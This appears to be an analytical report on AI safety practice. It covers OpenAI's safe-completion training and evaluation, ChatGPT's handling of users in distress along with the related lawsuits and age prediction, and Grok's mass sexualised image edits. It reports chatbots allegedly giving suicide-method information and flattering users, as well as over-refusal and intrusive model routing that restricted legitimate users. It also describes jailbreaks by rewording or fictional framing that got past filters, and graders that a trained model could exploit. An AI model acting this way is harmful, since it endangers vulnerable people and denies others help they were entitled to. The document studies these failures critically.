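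Models may have better information about whether a request is harmful than their refusals reflect. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Under some jailbreaks, the activations still marked a request as harmful even though the model answered it. Training models to do more than choose between answering and refusing might make better use of that information.

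### Judging the answer instead of the request

Cui and colleagues ended their paper by calling refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond usefully without giving the harmful part of an answer. OpenAI turned that idea into a training method. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with refusal training using two requests to o3, an OpenAI model trained that way. Both asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, one in dry technical language and the other beginning "Tell me how to". o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. An attacker could therefore get the details by choosing the drier wording, while an honest user who phrased the question clumsily would be refused.

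Given the dry version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier or a circuit model without numbers. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's announcement for general readers, presents this as the better response because the person might be either preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives. For someone preparing a display, though, it is less helpful than o3's answer. Safe completions replace some full answers, as well as some refusals, with limited answers.

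OpenAI first had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity. The old criterion was whether the user was seeking something too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one is whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. The model may now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of commonly known ones, without operational detail. Intent still counts when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would otherwise provide.

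Training then has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. To produce them, OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to each prompt and gives both to a reasoning model, which consults the policy and writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model checks the answers and discards unsafe ones. The new model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, but with the policy removed from the prompts, so it has to learn the policy instead of reading it. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3. Those models learned to comply or refuse, whereas the new one learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

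In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a mild or borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

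*r = h × s*

Under refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused, so a bare "I can't help with that" earned the full reward on any request the model was supposed to refuse. The new formula multiplies safety by helpfulness. The same reply still gets the full safety score, but its helpfulness is close to 0, so its reward is too.

### A lost key, scored three ways

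Suppose someone writes that they have lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it. They could be the cabinet's owner or a nosy colleague. Here are three possible answers with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*h × s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| How such locks work in general, how to order a replacement key, when to call a locksmith | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
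| Complete instructions for defeating the lock | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The limited answer gets a much higher reward. If the safety grader had scored the complete instructions at 0, their reward would also have been 0, however helpful they were. This is the advantage of multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Addition would give a perfectly helpful but totally unsafe answer 1, the same as a perfectly safe but useless one. Multiplication gives both 0, so an empty refusal gets no more reward than a totally unsafe answer. The model avoids the unsafe answer only because it can nearly always find another answer that scores more than 0.

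The formula can also reward the model for giving up a little safety to be more helpful. If extra detail raises the limited answer's helpfulness to 0.9 and lowers its safety to 0.9, the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The complete instructions would earn more than the original limited answer if the grader scored their safety above 0.7. In general, a full answer earns more than a perfectly safe limited one when its safety score is higher than the limited answer's helpfulness divided by the full answer's helpfulness.

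This is probably right for a filing cabinet, but it is more worrying in a subject such as virology, where the user may need exactly the detail that a limited answer withholds. If the best limited answer has a helpfulness of only 0.3, the full answer gets a higher reward unless the safety grader scores it below 0.3. OpenAI intends severe violations to score 0, which would prevent this, but the method then depends heavily on the grader recognising them.

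Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic, in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported preferring responses that were both within policy and more helpful, though without an explicit formula. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers only the content of the response towards explanations and alternatives. A developer can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

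### How the new method compared with refusal training

OpenAI made two comparisons. In the first, it trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and varied only the kind of safety training. In the second, it compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering). Those products also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so only the first comparison can isolate the effect of the safety training.

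The test set contained about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts on safety-related subjects, two thirds of which concerned illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model then sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, dual-use and malicious, and judged each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also graded helpfulness, giving 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice, 3 for partial help or useful alternatives, and 4 for a full answer. Only safe answers counted towards the helpfulness score.

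In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model to dual-use prompts and about as many to benign and malicious ones. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. It did slightly worse on safety when malicious prompts concerned illegal activity, plausibly because it attempted partial answers. GPT-5 Thinking improved on o3 by more, with safety gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but some of that may be because it is a more capable model.

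The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks. Replacing "I can't help with that" with a warning and a suggestion automatically raises the helpfulness score from 1 to 2 or 3, whether or not anybody wanted the suggestion. Some legitimate users do benefit, since OpenAI's intent grader leans towards labelling prompts malicious, including some that are arguably dual-use. XSTest would count many of the same answers differently, because Röttger and colleagues classed a response that only offered alternatives, such as advice to decorate a piñata instead of smashing it, as a full refusal. OpenAI's average helpfulness scores therefore can't be converted into a rate of false refusals.

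Yuan and colleagues also had another model, working without the policy, rate each unsafe answer by the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. In both comparisons, the safe-completion models' failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on those prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

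These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could improve them by producing more minor failures without reducing the number of serious ones. Yuan and colleagues also plotted severity across all answers, including safe ones, and saw the same shift towards milder harm, which largely rules out this explanation.

A more basic objection is that language models did the grading in both training and testing. If the graders share a blind spot, training will teach the new model to exploit it and the test won't reveal it. In its later system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low safety score for hateful content to a grader's mistake about requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. OpenAI investigated because the mistake made the model look worse than it was. Mistakes in the model's favour are less likely to be investigated.

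To check the graders, OpenAI had external reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. They judged safety by their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
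| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion models' answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many in the other. They also preferred these models when weighing helpfulness and safety together. This is the best evidence in the paper, since the reviewers applied neither OpenAI's policy nor its scoring scale. But they were knowledge workers, not specialists, so even careful reviewers may have missed dangerous details in a chemistry answer.

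### Limited answers that add up

Neither the graders nor the reviewers measured what someone could assemble from many answers. In training, both graders score one response at a time. A nosy colleague could ask how cabinet locks work, then, in a separate conversation, what tools a locksmith carries, then what usually goes wrong when a locksmith opens an old cabinet. Each reply might deserve full marks for safety, and the reward favours answering each question as fully as the policy allows. Together, the replies could come close to the instructions the model would have withheld.

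Refusal-trained models have the same weakness. Safe completions could make it worse, because limited answers add information to the collection that bare refusals would not. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is reassuring if the extra help consists of warnings, but less so if it consists of background knowledge. Yuan and colleagues averaged the two into one score, so their results can't show which kind of help increased.

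The objection is strongest in subjects where the main obstacle is a lack of general knowledge. Where the hard part is exact quantities or troubleshooting, even a hundred overviews may leave out what matters, and most will repeat textbook material. A model can also consider earlier messages in the same conversation, but it normally can't do so across conversations or accounts. OpenAI therefore relies on the outer layers there, and it lists better handling of context across conversations among its improvements for Astra.

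### Safe completions in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the method with making the faster version of GPT-5 significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests about violent and non-violent crime. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity. Resistance to known jailbreaks hardly changed. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the faster version avoided unsafe output 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Thinking did so 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3.

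All of these results use a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of responses in which a grading model finds no policy violation. A thoughtful limited answer and a bare refusal both count as successes, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The measure can show whether safe completions are safe, but not whether they are more useful than the refusals they replaced. OpenAI still named it as the primary metric in its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

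OpenAI also said in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that it runs safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because the vast majority of use happens there. This makes sense for safe completions in particular. The first stage of training teaches a model to reason about the policy before it answers, so the model is probably weakest at the settings that allow the least reasoning.

OpenAI claims that in its general tests Astra got better at completing unsafe requests safely and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, which "not_unsafe" does not measure. Safe completions should produce both gains, but the improvement did not extend to over-refusal in biology. OpenAI had also described cybersecurity as a natural fit for limited answers, yet its headline figure for Astra in that field is the share of disallowed requests that the model refuses.

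## ChatGPT and users in distress: a safety fix that restricted ordinary users

OpenAI scored its safe completions one answer at a time. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, a lawsuit drew attention to the responses an older model, GPT-4o, had allegedly given one teenager over several months.

### The Raine case

On 26 August Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April. Their claims are wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In the complaint, they say Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that the chatbot at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January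 2025 gave him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI removed a protocol that automatically ended conversations about suicide, and instructed the model to assume that users meant well. According to the lawsuit, as reported in Edwards's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (2025), a separate moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages, but no one intervened. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material.

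OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling Adam's death devastating but denying responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he got past the chatbot's warnings by claiming to be writing a character, and that OpenAI's terms of use forbid using the product for self-harm.

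The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a model can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a few terrible answers. A test that scored each answer separately would rate that model highly. Jailbreakers use role-play framing, such as the claim that a request is for a fictional character, but novelists make the same claim truthfully. The model could only have told the difference from the rest of the conversation.

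### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI described its safeguards for people in crisis in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Since early 2023, it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. Classifiers blocked answers that went against this training, with stronger protections for minors. The company admitted that these safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that went against the safeguards many messages later.

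OpenAI did not explain why this happens, but the way language models work suggests several reasons. One is that if most of the examples in a model's safety training were short, a conversation hundreds of messages long is unlike any of them. Wei and colleagues blamed this problem, which they called mismatched generalization, for many jailbreaks, but here it can occur without anyone looking for a weakness.

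The model's own replies also influence what it writes next, as they do in gradual escalation. After weeks of agreeing with someone in an intimate tone, it is less likely to switch abruptly to clinical caution. A model that agrees too readily makes this worse, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation the product may have to drop or condense the oldest messages, possibly including the one in which the person first said they were in danger.

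A classifier that checks messages one by one can miss signs of distress that depend on earlier messages. Suppose someone writes on Monday that they see no reason to go on, and on Thursday asks how to find a new home for their cat. The second message is worrying only because of the first. A classifier that reads it alone should give it a low score, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag people who are rehoming a cat because they are moving abroad.

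OpenAI said it was adjusting its thresholds because its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. This change helps with alarming messages that score too low, but not with innocent-looking ones. It also would not address the Raines' allegation that the system flagged hundreds of messages as alarming and no action followed.

### The first corrections

OpenAI set out a 120-day plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It promised to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI could introduce routing quickly because the models already existed. They were a sensible choice for conversations where a hasty reply could do harm, because they reason about the safety policy before answering.

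The parental controls followed later that month. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Rolls Out 'Age Prediction' In ChatGPT To Protect Teens* (2026). Parents cannot read the conversations. The controls don't protect adults or teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account.

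OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal responses, rating answers and advising on the approach. The company trained and evaluated the model using detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which it calls taxonomies. These guides covered emotional reliance on the chatbot, suicide and self-harm, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania.

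### What the October tests found

OpenAI published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated how often answers in real use fell short of its guides, and compared the updated model with the mid-August version of GPT-5. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. Automated graders scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

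| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, against August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired answers in automated tests, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

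ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by January 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026). At that size, 0.15% of users is 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% is 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially because these signs are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect.

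The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing of these results and the least favorable to OpenAI. The automated scores imply that undesired answers about psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. Clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with an older one than the automated tests did. The two evaluations used different conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But OpenAI used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it automatically, so the automated scores may overstate the improvement.

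The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That is modest agreement, since two people who each labelled half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Any single score for "the right response" to someone in distress therefore leaves out disagreement among professionals.

OpenAI chose difficult test conversations and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, for which it gives only the relative reduction. A 65% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would be very different outcomes for 1.2 million people. The company also built a set of long conversations likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on them. That result is the most relevant to the weakness it had admitted in August.

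The post does not report how often the updated model treated someone as in crisis when they weren't. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives. Many users had noticed these false positives before OpenAI published the post.

### Adults who objected to the switch

In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o objected that ChatGPT was moving them to another model without asking. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, responded to the "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), confirming that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. It worked message by message, and the switch was temporary. Users could find out which model was active by asking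 ChatGPT.

Sensitive and emotional topics are a much broader category than crises. OpenAI estimates that only one message in 2,000 contains any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent, whereas people often bring up grief, divorce and loneliness. Someone talking about a dead parent with the model they had chosen could find a different one answering halfway through, with no visible reason for the change. This isn't over-refusal in the strict sense, since they still got an answer, but it makes the service worse for a legitimate user, and a count of refusals would not include it.

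In mid-October 2025, Altman conceded on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many users who had no such problems. He said the company had now reduced the serious risks and could safely relax most of the restrictions. He made this claim about two weeks before OpenAI published the test results that were supposed to show how much safer the model had become.

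Altman also announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* (2026). OpenAI planned to replace one cautious setting for everybody with a strict version for minors and a looser one for adults, which required it to know who was an adult.

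### Age prediction arrives and adult mode doesn't

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. For users it classes as minors, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play, according to ETV Bharat.

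An adult whom the system misclassifies gets the same restrictions until they prove their age. They can do this by submitting a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company, or by uploading a passport or driving licence, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age*. OpenAI calls the process fast and simple, but somebody who uses ChatGPT to discuss things they wouldn't tell a friend may be reluctant to attach their face or passport to the account. Even if the system misclassified only 1% of adults, it would put a million of every 100 million adult users in the teenage version.

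Adult mode was due in the first quarter of 2026, but in March OpenAI put it on indefinite hold. Staff worried about unhealthy attachments to chatbots and about minors seeing sexual content, while investors saw considerable risk for little commercial gain, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual conversations and would have had to undo some of that training. The company said it first wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) links the decision to a wider shift towards products for businesses. In early September the feature still had no release date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

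Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened its restrictions for minors. On 18 August 2026 it launched a stricter version called ChatGPT for Teens and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot is not allowed to use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. In October OpenAI updated its support pages on age detection. The system also considers which topics a person often discusses, and can class an account as a teenager's even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

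OpenAI built the age check meant to let it treat adults more freely, but has so far used it mainly to restrict accounts it believes belong to minors. An adult misclassified as a minor now has to show identification to regain roughly the access they had before.

### Notes carried between conversations

A more precise remedy is to have the model consider earlier warning signs, so that it needs to be cautious with fewer people. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that it had retrained ChatGPT to notice signs of risk that build up over a conversation. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. In the earlier example, Monday's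 message would affect the answer to Thursday's question about the cat, even in a new chat, while other cat owners would get an ordinary reply.

OpenAI says that safe responses to difficult suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. These are again relative figures without a starting point, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary matters more than one in a single answer because it can affect the user's later, unrelated conversations.

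This time OpenAI tested the effect on ordinary users, who showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with the summaries and those written without them. That is reassuring about the general quality of the answers, but an average over everyday chats would barely change if the system had wrongly marked a few people as being at risk.

### Stricter defaults or a choice for adults

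Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from the split between teenagers and adults. The journalist Mike Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the teen version is an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful and could make it safer for everyone. He says the company leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable. Age is a poor proxy for vulnerability. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, has bipolar disorder, but he is 34, so an age check would have correctly classed him as an adult. He alleges that GPT-4o fed a weeks-long delusion, although he had repeatedly told it about his medication, and that it pushed him to attempt suicide.

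Elgan's argument is stronger for restrictions on a chatbot's manner than for restrictions on subject matter. A chatbot that claims to have feelings for its user deceives adults as much as children, and removing the claim takes away no information. Restrictions on subject matter affect adults who write novels about suicide, work in hospitals or look after depressed relatives. Even a change of manner is a loss for some people, though. The reaction to the router in September 2025 shows how much GPT-4o's tone meant to its users, and OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance is meant to detect that same attachment. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so users could no longer choose it.

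The hardest disagreement is over whether ChatGPT should end a conversation about self-harm. Lines is asking the court to order OpenAI to make this automatic, and the Raines say OpenAI once had such a protocol. Ending the conversation would prevent the failures late in long conversations that OpenAI admitted to. But it could also cut off people just as they finally told somebody about their distress, as well as people describing a crisis from years ago or asking how to help a friend. It has the same faults as a bare refusal, but the stakes are higher. It would be easier to justify if a person took over. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring ways to connect users with licensed therapists, but warned that this would take time.

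The argument for stricter rules is much stronger for minors, and state governments are now making it in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, and of building dependency through flattery and imitation of human emotion. They also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to get round.

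### Evidence from outside the company

The October 2025 results depend on OpenAI's definitions, its choice of conversations and clinicians from its own network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran an outside test before OpenAI made these corrections. *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* reported that the group's researchers classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. The chatbot typically gave a warning, then detailed, personalised help with the risky activity. This matches OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could fail, and it shows that a warning alone is weak evidence that an answer is safe. But the group wrote its own questions and applied its own standard of danger, so its result can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages. The test also didn't cover later models.

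Lawsuits can make complete conversations public and show whether failures continued after a correction. They don't show how common those failures are, since people sue over the worst cases and a complaint presents one side. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, allege that failures did continue. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say ChatGPT knew his age and, over three months, steered a discussion of Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. They also say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted no one.

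If the records support this account, the failure came after the router, the parental controls, the October update and the launch of age prediction. It would also be the kind of slow drift that checks on single messages are least able to catch. OpenAI announced its safety summaries three weeks after his death.

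## Grok's image editing: restrictions added after the harm

The people ChatGPT failed were its own users, so OpenAI could look for warning signs in their messages, but an image editor can harm people who have never used it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted publicly. xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs X, are sister companies controlled by Elon Musk. The companies restricted the tool only after it had made millions of these pictures.

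### How the tool developed

The fullest chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. Grok began generating images in August 2024. In March 2025 xAI let people request images by mentioning the @Grok account in a thread on X, and about a month later let them request edits to existing images the same way. In July, a new model, Grok Imagine, was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. In August xAI added "Spicy Mode", a setting on Grok's own website that allowed adult content including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European campaign and research group. Just before Christmas, X put an "Edit Image" button on pictures, including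 those other people had posted.

The @Grok account replies in public, while Grok's separate app and website, and the private chat inside X, show the result only to the user unless they share a link. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account, reasoning that the account involved no "new data processing". The Canadian regulator objected that a public reply shows the picture to everyone who can read the thread. In its assessment, xAI also rated the occasional sexualised deepfake (a realistic fake image of a real person) as a "low" risk. It considered individual bad actors, whose accounts it could ban, but not thousands of people making similar requests at once.

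### Why a photograph needs different checks

When a model generates a picture of an imaginary woman in a swimsuit, nobody is wronged, and a developer can decide whether to allow it from the picture alone. If a user supplies a photograph of a colleague, a similar picture may humiliate her. The developer then needs to know whether the person is real and recognisable, whether she is an adult and whether she agreed, and the user's request may contain none of this information.

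A filter can check requests for words about undressing. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it already filtered inputs and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child", but someone who uploads a photograph of a child doesn't need to type the word. The companies said that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocuous-sounding terms, whereas AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. The volume of images supports AI Forensics' finding. Some users no doubt disguised their requests, but more than half of the tool's pictures showed people in minimal clothing, and it is hard to believe that most users had to disguise what they wanted.

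A check on the uploaded photograph can detect a real face and estimate the person's age. These estimates are unreliable for people around 18, so a cautious system has to treat young-looking adults as minors. xAI also compared images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, but this method can't recognise an ordinary family photograph or a newly made fake.

A photograph doesn't show whether its subject has consented to an edit, and the Canadian regulator accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform. But X could have considered who posted the photograph. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies to somebody else's post, so refusing to edit people in photographs posted by other accounts would probably have stopped most of the abuse without any need to assess the images. Users could still have saved a photograph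 and uploaded it themselves. Grok did not always refuse even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to Reuters findings reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

A check on the finished image works however the user phrased the request, and it can compare the result with the original to see whether clothing has been removed. For *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 of Grok's pictures, then checked a selection by hand. A developer could run similar models before releasing each picture, so the check is technically feasible. If the developer blocked every sexualised edit of a real person, it wouldn't have to establish consent or age, but it would also refuse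 adults who wanted such pictures of themselves.

### How many images Grok made

AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes. Conger and colleagues then published two more estimates, one by the Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. All four counts cover pictures that @Grok posted on X, not those made in the app or on the website.

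| Who counted | Period | Pictures examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without filtering by content | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Genevieve Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | @Grok's posts that day | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 of 4.4 million | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
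| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised pictures of anyone, including in swimwear or underwear | 65%, or about 3 million |

The last two totals differ mainly because the Center included men and children. Its estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is close to the Times's figure. This agreement is useful because the Center is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on X. None of the counts distinguished images made with consent from those made without it, so they would include a swimsuit picture that a woman requested of herself.

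The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000. With so few examples, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls these images child sexual abuse material, but the Center's definition included swimwear, and no court or regulator had classified them individually. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of pictures showed people who looked 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini. This figure is not directly comparable with the Center's, because many of those people were not in minimal clothing.

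The companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December and started their crisis protocol that day. @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. Three days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Over the next nine days @Grok posted 14 times as many images as in the previous nine. Most of the pictures in these counts were therefore posted after the companies knew about the problem.

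X's own figures are much smaller. By 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That count covers only one country and only posts that users reported. xAI could not provide a figure for its app and website because it had no reliable way to count.

### Restricting who, then what

The first restriction was a paywall, which the companies date to 8 January and AI Forensics to 9 January. Only subscribers to X's premium service could generate images through @Grok, but the paywall put no new limits on what they could make. The number of images fell sharply. Verified users made 22% of them before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. People who didn't pay could still use the "Edit Image" button or Grok's app and website.

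A paywall makes users easier to trace because subscribers leave payment details, but paying X doesn't give anyone permission to undress a stranger in an image. As a filter, the paywall blocked non-subscribers' requests to @Grok even when they were harmless, and it didn't block any harmful requests from subscribers.

In mid-January, X announced that nobody would be able to get "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" from @Grok, and that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had begun blocking sexualised deepfakes on @Grok on 8 January. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of pictures showing minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. This supports xAI's claim, because a paywall alone would reduce the number of pictures without necessarily changing what they showed.

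Conger and colleagues found that, under the new limit, @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This gap would exist if the filter screened for particular garments instead of checking whether the finished picture sexualised someone.

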